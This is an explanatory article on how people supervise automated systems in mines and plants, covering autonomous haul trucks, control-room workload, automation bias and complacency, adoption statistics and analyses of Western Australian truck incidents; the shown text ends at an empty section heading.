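# Human Oversight of AI-Assisted Decisions in Mining and Heavy Industry

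## What do algorithms decide in a mine or plant, and what is left to people?

Human oversight of AI-assisted decisions in mining and heavy industry means that people monitor an automated system, understand its output, and can correct, override or stop it. Computers have controlled process plants for more than forty years, and driverless haul trucks, which carry ore and waste rock out of a pit, have worked in surface mines for well over ten. Other software now recommends machine settings, diagnoses faults and warns of hazards. People supervise all of these systems, and they or their employers are accountable for what happens. How much a supervisor can do varies greatly between systems.

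### Four decisions in one shift

In an invented but typical day shift at an open-pit copper mine, a loaded autonomous truck pulls away from the excavator. Fleet software tracks the machines in the pit by satellite navigation, and the truck's own sensors detect obstacles. The software assigns a dump point and a route and reserves the stretch of road ahead, and the truck drives off without anyone approving the assignment. The fleet controller, who supervises and assigns work to autonomous machines from the control room, can change the assignment or stop the truck. People driving ordinary vehicles nearby can see the reserved stretch on a site awareness display, which shows the positions and intended paths of autonomous machines. If the truck's route conflicts with someone else's, they have only seconds to react, and a truck at 40 km/h covers about 11 metres per second.

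The ore goes to the concentrator, the plant that separates mineral from rock, where a grinding mill (a huge rotating drum) breaks it up. Software reads the mill's power draw, the weight of the load inside and the rate at which ore arrives, and recommends cutting the feed by 5 per cent. The plant operator can accept the figure, change it or ignore it, and has some minutes to decide because a mill fills gradually. This is an advisory system because a person must accept and carry out the action it recommends. The same software could also run in closed-loop control, applying its own settings without an operator's approval each time.

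Vibration sensors on a slurry pump feed a diagnostic program, which reports a worn bearing. A maintenance planner decides whether to stop the pump today or wait for the next planned shutdown. The planner may have days to decide, and can send someone to inspect the pump first.

A detector near the chemical tanks measures hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas that some copper-plant reagents can release. The reading passes a set limit and a siren sounds. Everyone in the area has to leave, possibly in less than a minute, so it makes no sense to investigate first.

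### Stages and degree of automation

Researchers usually classify such systems using a scheme from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A machine can do much or little of the work at each stage.

| Decision | Acquires information | Analyses it | Selects the action | Carries it out |
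|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas warning | Detector | Detector, by comparing one reading with a limit | People, following the site's emergency plan | People |
| Pump fault | Sensors | Software, by combining many readings | Maintenance planner | Maintenance crew |
| Mill setting | Sensors | Software | Software proposes, plant operator decides | Plant operator |
| Truck route | Sensors and fleet software | Software | Software | Truck |

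The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, across stages that run from presenting information to choosing and carrying out an action. It rises when the machine does more within a stage or takes on later stages, so the table runs from lowest to highest. Switching the mill to closed-loop control would give it about the same degree of automation as the truck.

The scale can only rank systems by degree of automation, and sometimes it can't do that. A simple cut-out that stops the pump whenever its temperature passes a limit does almost no analysis but acts without anyone's consent. The diagnostic program for the pump does a lot of analysis but never acts, so neither system is clearly more automated than the other.

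The lumberjack effect (the higher the tree, the harder the fall) is the prediction that as the degree of automation rises, routine performance improves and workload drops, but people understand the situation less well and cope worse when the automation fails. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) found part of this effect among 204 university students in simulated air traffic control. Some students had software that highlighted aircraft on converging paths, and others had software that resolved the conflicts. When the software missed a conflict, the students with the more automated version took longer to step in.

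Experts in a realistic setting may behave differently. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, put licensed nuclear crews in a full simulator of their plant. The crews understood the situation better with more automation, and the expected problems when automation failed did not appear. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, argue that the experiment did not properly test the prediction. Nuclear crews are the nearer comparison for a concentrator control room, but none of these participants worked in a mine, and a single disputed experiment is weak evidence that expertise prevents those problems.

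### What kind of software it is

The stages describe what a system does and leave open how it arrives at its output. That also affects what a supervisor can catch.

The gas alarm follows a fixed rule that anyone can read, and the same gas reading always gives the same result. It goes wrong when the sensor drifts, the detector is in the wrong place, or someone has chosen a bad limit.

The mill software may use model-based control. It uses equations for how the load and power respond to a change in feed to predict the effect of several settings over the next few minutes, then picks the best one. If the equations no longer match the plant, for example because the ore has become harder or the mill's lining has worn down, the recommendations can get steadily worse even when every sensor is working perfectly.

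A machine-learning diagnostic program classifies new vibration records by their resemblance to old ones instead of using such equations. Engineers train it on records from healthy pumps and from pumps with known faults. It may misclassify a fault that was rare or absent in the training records, sometimes with a high confidence score.

Language-model assistants are the newest addition. A technician can ask why a pump tripped and get an answer drawn from manuals and maintenance logs, if the site has connected them. These assistants run on general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the performance of such systems "jagged" because leading ones may do well on difficult tasks and still fail at simpler ones. This makes it harder for a supervisor to know when to trust an assistant, since success on hard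 questions would normally be a reason to trust its answers to easy ones.

So evidence about one kind may not carry over to another. A false gas alarm gives the worker a siren and no reasoning to question, while a wrong answer from a language model can come with a fluent explanation. Researchers have to measure separately whether that explanation makes the error easier or harder to spot. A single product can also combine several kinds, such as a trained obstacle detector with fixed rules about who gives way.

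### Names for the ways it goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output too much weight and neglect other information. Suppose the mill software recommends more feed while the trend on the next screen shows that the mill is already overfilling. An operator who looks only at the recommendation, because it has usually been right, shows this bias. Accepting the recommendation would be a commission error, which means acting on a wrong recommendation or diagnosis. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a pump seal might leak for two days while the vibration monitor shows green and nobody checks the pump.

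Complacency means checking an automated function less than its actual reliability warrants. A missed failure alone does not prove complacency, because someone who inspects a very dependable detector once a month may be checking sensibly even if they miss its one failure in ten years. A case from Western Australia in January 2018 looks more like complacency. A light vehicle drove through an intersection less than 10 metres from an autonomous truck that had braked for it, and the driver neither stopped nor reported the event. In *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024) think the driver probably trusted the truck to stop, though they allow that the driver may simply have lost track of the situation.

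Situation awareness is knowing the current state of the process and its surroundings and being able to predict what comes next. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues illustrate its loss with an August 2014 collision between an autonomous truck and a water cart, which sprays haul roads to keep dust down. Staff had released a turning loop for the truck in the control system, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground or told people what the loop was for. The water cart driver had a display that could show the truck's path but was still not fully aware of where the truck was about to go.

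The opposite failing is disuse, which means ignoring or switching off automation that would have helped. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a possible example from a process plant, where night-shift operators would turn off the automatic control and run the process by hand unless a manager stayed on site. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) name false alarms as a common cause of disuse and trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the hazard is. A detector might catch 99 per cent of leaks and sound falsely on 1 per cent of the checks when there is no leak. If only one check in 10,000 coincides with a leak, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. Workers who learn from these false alarms to ignore the detector will also ignore it when the leak is real.

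The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reported that experts as well as novices over-rely on machines, showing both complacency and automation bias. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for a person's attention, as they ordinarily do in most control rooms. The review predates language-model assistants, so its findings concern older kinds of decision aid.

### Bainbridge's ironies

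Bainbridge's paper explains why the job itself might cause these failings. A designer who considers the operator unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection, and must also monitor the system and take over when it fails.

Operators need skills to take over a process manually, and those skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After a long period of monitoring, a veteran may handle the plant like a beginner. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often. Operators also need a sense of what the plant is doing right now. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might come in a quarter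 to half an hour before their shift to build this up, but an operator who takes over in response to an alarm does not have that time. Manual take-over also usually means that something has already gone wrong, so it requires more skill than normal running.

Watching is no easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance have shown that even motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to monitor the process, but it is then unclear who would notice if the alarms failed. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. If a tank has a growing leak, the controller keeps opening the inlet valve further to hold the level steady, so the level looks normal until the valve is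 fully open.

Bainbridge also argues that if a company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors, and faster, than a person can, then no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear how reliable that judgement is if human judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place.

How much this matters depends on the time available. Bainbridge considered manual shutdown workable where the process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. On this reasoning, a plant operator can be a safeguard against a bad mill setting, but a fleet controller is a much weaker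 one against a truck that is already sliding.

Bainbridge's five-page paper argues from earlier studies and reports no new experiment. Bainbridge acknowledged that operators who deal with frequent alarms all day get plenty of practice. The problem should therefore be worst where automation works best, and Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes the same problem as an "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation makes a supervisor less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats Bainbridge's observation that monitoring cannot be unskilled work, because an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for.

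Her description of a bored watcher fits a steadily running concentrator better than a truck control room. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote a fleet controller who looked after about 25 trucks on average and called the work "relentless". She also suspected that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on skills from their years of manual operation, which later generations would not have. That concern may apply well to mines, where a controller who has never driven a haul road belongs to the later generation.

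### How far the equipment has spread

GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) put the number of autonomous haul trucks at surface mines at 5,684 in July 2026. This includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which are equipped for driverless operation but may not yet run that way, so the number driving themselves is lower by an unknown amount. For earlier years, GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, July 2024* (2024) and GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector 2025 Industry Research* (2025) give totals counted the same way, and Mining Technology gives the Chinese figure for 2024. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

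| Count in July | World | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
| 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
| 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

Almost all the recent growth has been in China. Outside China, the count rose by only 99 trucks in the last year. Some of the increase may also come from better tracking. Thompson (2026) notes in *The physical AI divide*, a sponsored article, that GlobalData counts the trucks it has identified, which may not be the whole fleet.

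Autonomous machines are still a small minority. *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (Robarts, 2025) reports GlobalData's estimate that 4.2 per cent of haul trucks, underground loaders and surface drills were autonomous, autonomous-ready or remotely operated in late 2025, up from under 1 per cent in 2020. Ten mines held 30 per cent of these machines. For drills alone, GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Surface Blasthole Drills in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 426 in June 2026. These figures exclude mill controllers, diagnostic programs and gas detectors.

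Geography limits how widely the evidence applies. All 53 truck incidents that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues analysed happened in Western Australia between 2010 and 2021. About two thirds of the trucks in the 2026 count are in China, and many of them come from Chinese manufacturers whose machines were rare in the market when those incidents happened.

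## How do control room staff supervise autonomous mining machines?

Most published accounts of how people supervise these machines come from Australia too, and those about haul trucks come mainly from Western Australia. They describe trucks that drive themselves but need people to keep their map accurate, clear obstacles and get them moving again when they are stuck.

### One truck through a cycle

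An autonomous truck navigates using a digital model of the pit that shows the roads, intersections, dump areas and windrows (banks of earth that mark the edges). Staff called builders draw this model and update it as the pit changes. The truck's software treats the model as correct, so if a crew puts up a new windrow and nobody surveys it, the truck can reverse through it.

Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, in the World Safety Organization's *World Safety Journal* (2022), describe a simple division of labour in which an algorithm drives the trucks and the control room assigns them to deliver the day's plan. In practice, software also does much of the assigning. The fleet controller sets priorities and can redirect any truck. Between the controller's interventions, the software reassigns trucks as conditions change, sometimes turning one around while it is waiting in a queue.

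As the truck moves off, the system projects its intended path, called the permission line, onto the road ahead. Nearby drivers can see this line on their site awareness displays. Their vehicles broadcast their own positions, and the system draws a safety zone around each one. If that zone touches the truck's lane, the truck brakes. A vehicle without this equipment needs an escort. The display helps only if the driver reads it in time, and Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe one vehicle whose display was between the front seats, outside the driver's field of view.

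The truck's sensors have to detect anything that doesn't broadcast its position, such as a fallen rock. One mineworker watched a truck stop for a cow and drive on once the cow had crossed. Often, though, the truck stops and waits for a person to decide whether the object matters. Pascoe (2023), in *From truck driver to systems engineer*, lists clearing detected objects among the jobs left for people, along with building the virtual mine and calling trucks in to be loaded. A controller who clears an object from a distance can't see what is behind the truck, so the decision depends on how accurately someone describes the scene over the radio.

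A truck also stops when it loses contact with the network. If it can't restart by itself, someone has to drive out to it, climb into the cab, switch it to manual mode and move it.

### A stopped truck may be about to move

Recovery is risky because a truck can be stationary for several reasons. It may be in what the Western Australian regulator calls autonomous, exception, suspended or manual mode.

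In exception mode, the truck has stopped because the system has found a problem, such as a vehicle in its path. It looks parked, but once the problem clears, it can return to autonomous mode and drive off without human approval. A recovery crew can clear the problem by accident if they park beside the truck and switch off their own vehicle, because the safety zone around that vehicle disappears and the truck's path is clear again. Two trucks moved off in this way in December 2019 while people were boarding or about to board them. Anyone approaching a truck should first check its lights to confirm that it is in suspended mode.

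In manual mode, the person in the cab drives the truck. After a restart, the truck may not broadcast its position immediately, and until it does, other trucks may not detect where it is. The driver may get no warning of this.

The table sets out who decides what during normal running, and what only the people in the pit can find out.

| Question | Truck and fleet software | Fleet controller | Field staff |
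|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the truck go next? | Choose a job and a route | Sets priorities, can redirect the truck | Excavator operator sets the loading point |
| How fast can it go? | Apply the limit for that stretch | Can lower the limit or close the road | Know how wet and slippery the road is |
| Is something in the way? | Stop for a detected object | Can clear the object remotely | Can see what the object is |
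| Is the map right? | Assume that it is | Sees the map but not the ground | Can compare the map with the ground |

The condition of the road surface is the clearest example of something control room staff can't find out on their own. A human driver learns that a particular ramp is clay and gets slippery in rain. The trucks Pascoe studied didn't store this kind of information, so after one slid, the next would take the ramp the same way unless someone had changed the settings.

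### Loaders and dozers

An underground loader scoops up broken rock and carries it through a tunnel to a dump point. The operator fills the bucket by remote control, using cameras, and then switches the loader to autonomous mode. The loader drives to the dump point, tips its load and goes to the next loading point the operator has chosen. Meanwhile, the operator can fill another loader's bucket.

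Mines keep all other vehicles and people out of the area where these loaders run, so the operator does not have to watch for other traffic. Someone must still be certain that the area is empty before starting the machines. Because operators are not in the cab, they also cannot feel how rough the ride is. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found that some therefore let their loaders travel at speeds that caused extra maintenance.

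Semi-autonomous dozers, which push loose rock in long parallel strips at surface coal mines, work in a similar way. The operator assigns a dozer to a strip and does the first push by remote control. The dozer then repeats the push by itself until the job is finished or it has made 12 passes, at which point the operator has to reconnect. One person may supervise up to four dozers. The workstation shows four large camera views for the selected dozer and two small ones for each of the others in a side panel, so an operator sorting out a fault on one dozer can easily miss trouble at another. In 2019, a dozer reversed into an excavator while the operator was dealing with a fault on a different dozer.

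### What the work is like

Recent sources show that supervising autonomous mining machines is a growing occupation. Evans reports in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* that the Roy Hill iron ore mine finished converting all 78 of its haul trucks to driverless operation in late 2025. At Newmont's Boddington gold mine, many former truck drivers and drill operators now supervise machines from a control room, though some employees left rather than retrain. The trade publication Skillings reports that the mining company Freeport had found new roles for 217 haul-truck drivers by mid-September 2025. Some moved to supporting the autonomous system and others to jobs such as operating shovels.

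The usual figure of about 25 trucks per controller comes from interviews in Pascoe's thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020). At that ratio, three or four controllers on shift would cover Roy Hill's 78 trucks, but Evans does not say how many the mine uses.

Pascoe, who worked at a Western Australian mine, interviewed 25 people there in 2018 and early 2019, including control room staff, field technicians and drivers of manned equipment. One controller said that 40 drivers in a manned operation could each think for themselves, whereas one controller and one builder now planned everything for 25 trucks. This is one person's description, and Pascoe did not measure anyone's workload. The interviewees rated their trust in the trucks at a median of 9 out of 10, but about half had seen a truck do something they had not expected.

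*Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms* (Chirgwin, 2021) covers more sites, with seven control rooms at four companies mining coal and iron ore in Australia. Over six years, Chirgwin watched controllers at work, compared their task lists, talked informally with more than 100 people in the industry and spent five months working as a controller.

Several controllers who had run both manned and autonomous fleets told Chirgwin that automation had increased their mental load, although they had expected it to make their lives easier. Many of the tasks were the same as before but came up more often, so controllers had something to do every few minutes and often two things at once. The controller was responsible for 52 of the 232 tasks involved in running a fleet, while the next busiest role had 17. Some of this work looks avoidable. All the controllers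 Chirgwin interviewed had to write shift reports by hand, although the fleet system could already record much of what happened.

In control rooms on mine sites, it was not unusual for a controller to go up to six hours without a break, even to use the toilet, and some went the whole shift. Often nobody was available to take over. Several controllers fell asleep at their desks. Breaks seemed to be better at one of the control centres in the city.

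Chirgwin knew the job well and noticed that the control rooms looked calm and orderly to a visitor but felt quite different from the controller's chair. But the study has weaknesses, because Chirgwin was employed at the control rooms it covered, the interviews were informal, and nobody measured mental load with a standard test before and after automation. All seven rooms were also short of skilled controllers at least some of the time, and some people had to run manned and autonomous trucks together. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that controllers were overloaded than of how much of the extra load came from automation and how much from having too few people.

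Sharon Parker, a researcher on technology and work whom Evans interviewed, worries that people who watch automated systems will become complacent. Complacency can easily occur alongside overload. The earlier research on complacency found that people check a machine less when other tasks compete for their attention. A controller with three radio calls waiting, for example, has good reason not to check a truck that seems to be running normally.

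### Nobody has the whole picture

At a mine with autonomous machines, no single person has all the information needed to predict what will happen next. The knowledge is spread across people and equipment, and it stays accurate only if they keep exchanging it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues call this distributed situation awareness, whereas situation awareness usually refers to what one person knows.

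Suppose a water cart driver has just soaked a ramp. The driver knows the ramp is slippery but may not know that six loaded trucks are on their way. The controller knows about the trucks and can slow them down, but can't see the ramp. Unless one of them calls the other, the trucks will arrive at normal speed.

The August 2014 collision with a water cart, at the intersection that nobody had marked on the ground, involved this kind of gap. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* adds that the control room operator had directed the truck to turn there, but the water cart driver did not know about the turn.

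Talking can help, but it takes up the controller's time. Calls come in by radio and telephone, and at some sites people also walk in with questions. Someone calling from the pit can't tell whether the controller is already on another call, or how long the last request will take. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that this causes frustration and conflict, particularly when the controller has little field experience and has rarely met the caller.

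Moving the control room to a city makes these exchanges harder. Rio Tinto's centre near Perth Airport coordinates trucks, trains and drills more than 1,500 km away. A controller there can't see from the window whether it is raining at the mine, or hear over lunch that a ramp is breaking up. They learn of such things only through a screen or a call, and someone in the pit has to realise that a call is worth making. Chirgwin revisited one control room after it moved from the mine to a city, and found that the controllers seemed to have lost some of their authority to make decisions. Many now drove for more than half an hour each way, on top of a 12-hour shift.

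A city control room also opens the job to people who can't fly to a remote mine for weeks at a time. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe one mine that supervises loaders from both the site and a city office for this reason. It is plausible that distance may harm awareness, and this fits what controllers report, but these studies didn't test it directly. Neither Burgess-Limerick and colleagues nor Chirgwin compared how quickly or accurately controllers responded before and after a move.

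A recent World Mining Congress study suggests that operators can have trouble supervising machines even from a short distance. The researchers interviewed ten people, five of them control room operators, at an underground mine that began introducing automated loaders in 2022, and observed the work for three days. The operators had camera views, machine readings and traffic-light warnings on their screens, but no audible alarms, and they missed the sound and vibration of the loader. They relied on handovers of varying quality to learn what had happened before their shift. Some felt isolated because the underground crew worked a different shift. Opinions on workload differed, and some operators said long periods of monitoring were more demanding.

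Ten interviews at one mine can't show how common these problems are. More sound might not help, either. At another mine, Northparkes, the loaders had microphones, but the operators left the audio off because the noise was a nuisance. An alarm that sounds only when something needs attention might work better than constant engine noise, but the loader study did not test one.

In automated longwall coal mines, a machine cuts along a long underground face. Miners take turns between the surface control room and the face on different shifts, so the person at the screen has recently been underground. This is much harder to arrange when the control room is 1,500 km away.

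### Can one person oversee a fleet?

The number of machines per person varies widely, and none of the figures comes from a controlled study.

| Machine | Machines per person | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Haul truck | About 25, with a builder's help | One controller's account at one mine |
| Surface dozer | Up to 4 | One workstation design; operators began with 2 |
| Underground loader | 3 | Crews at Northparkes found 4 too tiring |
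| Blast-hole drill | 3 | One workstation design |

The low numbers for loaders and dozers make sense because the operator has to drive each machine for part of its cycle. In a hypothetical example, filling a loader's bucket takes one minute and the trip to the dump and back takes three. One person could keep four loaders moving, but only by filling buckets continuously, which would be exhausting and leave no time to look at anything else. With three loaders, the same person would have one free minute in every four.

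Autonomous haul trucks don't need to be driven remotely in normal operation, so the number one controller can supervise depends on how often something goes wrong or someone calls. A controller supervising 25 trucks can manage some parts of oversight much better than others.

A controller cannot watch every truck continuously. An hour split equally among 25 trucks gives each one 2.4 minutes of attention, even if the controller does nothing else. Controllers must therefore depend on the system to flag trucks that need help, and they will tend to miss problems that it does not flag.

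Controllers don't always understand why the software makes the choices it does. In Pascoe's interviews, staff described trucks taking the longest route to the crusher without the controller knowing why. Delays on the usual road had changed the average travel times in the system. The choice was reasonable, but a controller who can't tell a reasonable detour from a fault has to either trust the software or spend time investigating.

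A controller can step in only if there is enough time. In one 2017 incident, an empty truck going down a wet ramp lost its grip and came to rest nine seconds later. No controller could have noticed the slide, understood it and done anything useful in that time. The initial investigation pointed to overwatering of the ramp. A controller could have closed the ramp beforehand if someone had called to say how wet it was.

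A busy controller can be too late even for slower problems. Suppose requests arrive at random and take two minutes each on average, with some much longer than others, and the controller handles them one at a time. If handling requests takes up a fraction $\rho$ of the hour, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of $2\rho/(1-\rho)$ minutes. The average wait is 4 minutes with 20 requests an hour, 10 minutes with 25, and 28 minutes with 28. These numbers are also invented, though 20 to 25 requests an hour would match Chirgwin's description of something to do every few minutes. A real controller would deal with urgent calls first, but has to answer a call to find out whether it is urgent.

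One person can meaningfully oversee the plan for a fleet of about 25 trucks, including where they go, which roads are open and how fast they may drive, but not how each truck drives from moment to moment. Preventing collisions therefore has to depend on the trucks' own braking, on keeping people and trucks apart, and on field staff who can see the danger. This may still be safer than using manned trucks, since Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report a much lower collision risk with autonomous ones, though that reduction can't be credited to a controller watching every truck.

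The queueing example also suggests that trucks per person is a poor way to set staffing. The same 25 trucks may need little attention on a dry, quiet night, but far more than one person can give them when it rains, the network drops out and several trucks stop at once. A mine that staffs its control room for average demand will have too few people when oversight matters most.

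## What do mine incidents show about people's reliance on automation?

Since no controller can watch 25 trucks at once, mines depend on the trucks to brake for obstacles and on everyone nearby to know what a truck will do next. Incident records suggest that this works better than manned haulage did. They also include a few detailed accounts of failures, though it is often hard to tell whether the people involved trusted the machines too much.

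### The safety gain

Haul truck incidents at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia fell by more than 90 per cent, from 589 per million hours driven in the 2014 financial year to 51 in 2018, while the mine moved from manned to autonomous trucks. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, studied 998 truck incidents recorded in the mine's own safety database. Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023), in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, identify the mine as Jimblebar.

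The rate fell unevenly. It rose to 858 in 2015, was still 540 in 2017, and then dropped by nine tenths in a single year. Over the whole period, driverless trucks averaged 866 incidents per million hours and manned trucks 968, a difference of only 11 per cent. Pascoe and colleagues also give an average of 921 for both kinds of truck together, which is higher than the rate in any single year. That is impossible, so some of these numbers must be wrong. The 90 per cent figure is therefore less reliable than its frequent repetition suggests.

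The definition of an incident also matters. Of the 566 incidents with manned trucks, 136 were injuries to people in or on the truck, many to the back, shoulders or neck. Taking the driver out of the cab prevents most of these injuries, which is a benefit but has little to do with how well people and autonomous machines work together. By contrast, staff had filed many of the driverless incidents as financial losses, and Pascoe found them only after widening the search beyond health and safety. A company that counts only its safety category could miss such events.

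BHP and Rio Tinto have made comparisons of their own, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick report.

| Comparison | Events counted | Manned | Autonomous | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jimblebar, 2014 to 2018 | All recorded truck incidents per million hours | 968 | 866 | 11% |
| Jimblebar against BHP's mines without autonomous trucks | Collisions | Not given | Not given | 75% |
| Rio Tinto's surface mines | Collision near misses per million truck hours | 2.76 | 0.27 | 90% |

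Both company figures concern collisions, so automation may prevent collisions much better than it prevents other incidents. Neither comparison is controlled. Most of Rio Tinto's autonomous sites are in Australia, for example, and its mines elsewhere may differ in other ways. But automation is likely to reduce collisions. Manned trucks at Jimblebar failed to give way to each other 74 times, while driverless trucks never failed to, because the system reserves each stretch of road for one truck at a time. A reduction in collisions is therefore more credible than any particular percentage.

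### What the regulator's summaries contain

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, a team based mainly at the University of Queensland, found 53 incidents involving autonomous haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021 in the Western Australian regulator's published summaries of incidents reported by mines. In 18 of these, a manned vehicle entered the path reserved for a truck and the truck braked. Seven of those 18 ended in a collision. In another ten incidents, a truck lost its grip on a wet road. Some of the rest had nothing to do with automation. In one, lightning struck a truck and made a tyre explode, which could have been much worse with a driver on board.

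The truck slides provide little evidence of how much anyone trusted the trucks. On 16 March 2019, an empty truck travelling at about 14 km/h at Jimblebar slid in the rain into the path of a loaded one travelling at 27 km/h. Nobody was hurt. AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident* quotes the regulator, then called the Department of Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety (DMIRS). BHP had told DMIRS that it did not apply its speed restrictions because the weather changed so suddenly. DMIRS ordered the mine to put adequate controls in place while it investigated. The control room staff may have assumed that the trucks would cope with rain, or they may not have known about the rain in time. BHP's explanation fits the second possibility better.

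Both autonomous and manned trucks can slide. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2024) lists an empty autonomous truck and a manned truck that each spun 180 degrees in the same week. Haight and Burgess-Limerick say it is not known whether autonomous trucks lose traction more often than manned ones, but they think an experienced, alert driver would probably notice a wet road and slow down.

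### An unmarked intersection

The August 2014 collision between an autonomous truck and a water cart also happened at Jimblebar, on a night shift. The truck was about to turn into the loop, which was not marked on the ground, and the water cart was coming the other way. The cart's driver had a site awareness display but could see no sign of an intersection on the road. WorkSafe WA did not record what the driver expected, but a driver in that position could naturally assume that the truck would go straight on. By the time the driver realised it was turning, it was too late to get out of the way. The truck detected the cart but was travelling too fast to stop. The driver had minor injuries.

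The regulator listed the direct causes as the crossing paths, the unmarked and unexplained loop, and the truck's inability to respond quickly enough at about 40 km/h. It listed the contributory causes as poor procedures for changing roads in the control system and the driver's incomplete awareness of the truck's path. Only the last cause concerns the driver, and it does not show over-reliance, because misreading the display would leave a driver unaware of the path, just as never looking at it would.

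In other incidents, people looked at the display and still ended up in danger. In March 2016, another water cart operator saw an autonomous truck on the screen, decided there was enough room to turn, and kept going. The truck braked, but its wheels locked and the two vehicles collided. In June 2019, a light tower was shining at a water cart's windscreen, so the operator used the map display to find the autonomous trucks. The operator misread one truck's position and stopped three metres from it. In January 2015, a light vehicle driver saw a truck's lights and looked on the screen for its permission line. He could not find the line and was zooming out when the truck turned towards him.

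All three people were checking, so complacency is a poor explanation. A hard-to-read display better explains the 2015 and 2019 cases. The 2016 operator may have trusted the picture on the screen too much, but people also misjudge gaps when looking through a windscreen.

Pascoe and colleagues found that among manned machines at Jimblebar, those cleaning up around the excavators had the most incidents with driverless trucks. The system can switch a truck's lane from one side of an excavator to the other, and dozer operators who were not watching their displays were surprised when a truck arrived. Dozer operators also have to watch the blade and the ground, so it would be harsh to call this complacency.

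### Stopped trucks that moved again

The December 2019 incident, in which two trucks moved off as workers were boarding them, began when a communications trailer failed and network coverage shrank. The trucks stopped. Staff believed all the autonomous trucks in the area had lost their connection and could not restart by themselves. Two operators went to board the trucks and drive them away, and other workers switched off the vehicles nearby.

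According to DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), both trucks were still connected and had stopped for the safety zone around other vehicles that had lost their connection. When someone switched off the last of those vehicles, the trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command. One operator got into the cab of one truck and took control. The other moved aside as the second truck drove past.

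The lights on each truck showed that it was in exception mode and could restart, but the operators did not look at them. DMIRS named three direct causes:

- The operators tried to board trucks that were not under their control.
- They did not identify that the trucks were in exception mode.
- Switching off the nearby vehicles let the trucks return to autonomous mode.

The incident's contributing causes included poor understanding of the modes, too little backup in the network, staff's ability to override safety-critical functions, and the trucks' failure to detect a person about to board.

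DMIRS also thought that earlier communication problems "may have desensitised" the operators to the danger. This is the closest the report comes to describing complacency, since people who have recovered many stalled trucks without trouble may stop checking the lights. But the main error was mode confusion, a mistaken belief about what state a machine is in. This was almost the opposite of over-trust, because the workers thought the trucks could do less by themselves than they could.

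A driver in the cab can rely on automation that is no longer in control. In June 2014, a driver calibrating an autonomous truck apparently switched it to manual mode by accident, and presumably thought the software was still steering. Fifteen seconds later, the truck ran up onto a windrow.

At least two other collisions happened after a network fault stopped a truck. At Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in February 2019, an autonomous truck was reversing when the wi-fi failed, and it stopped. When coverage returned, its laser sensor detected another autonomous truck parked behind it. It stayed still at first, but then reversed into the parked truck. Fortescue's chief executive said the autonomous system had not failed, while Haight and Burgess-Limerick consider it clear that there was some kind of communications error.

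The other collision involved an excavator operator at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. Australia's Mining Monthly reported it in November 2023 and gives a fuller account in *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*. When the network failed, the operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. The network came back as the operator was returning, and an autonomous truck that had been waiting to be loaded reversed into the excavator before the operator could move the boom clear. Nobody was hurt. The state's chief inspector of coal mines said the equipment had no defects, and the inspectorate told mines to review how they restart after an outage. The operator may have assumed that a truck without a network would stay where it was, which was true only until the network returned.

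### Fourteen seconds at Wilpinjong

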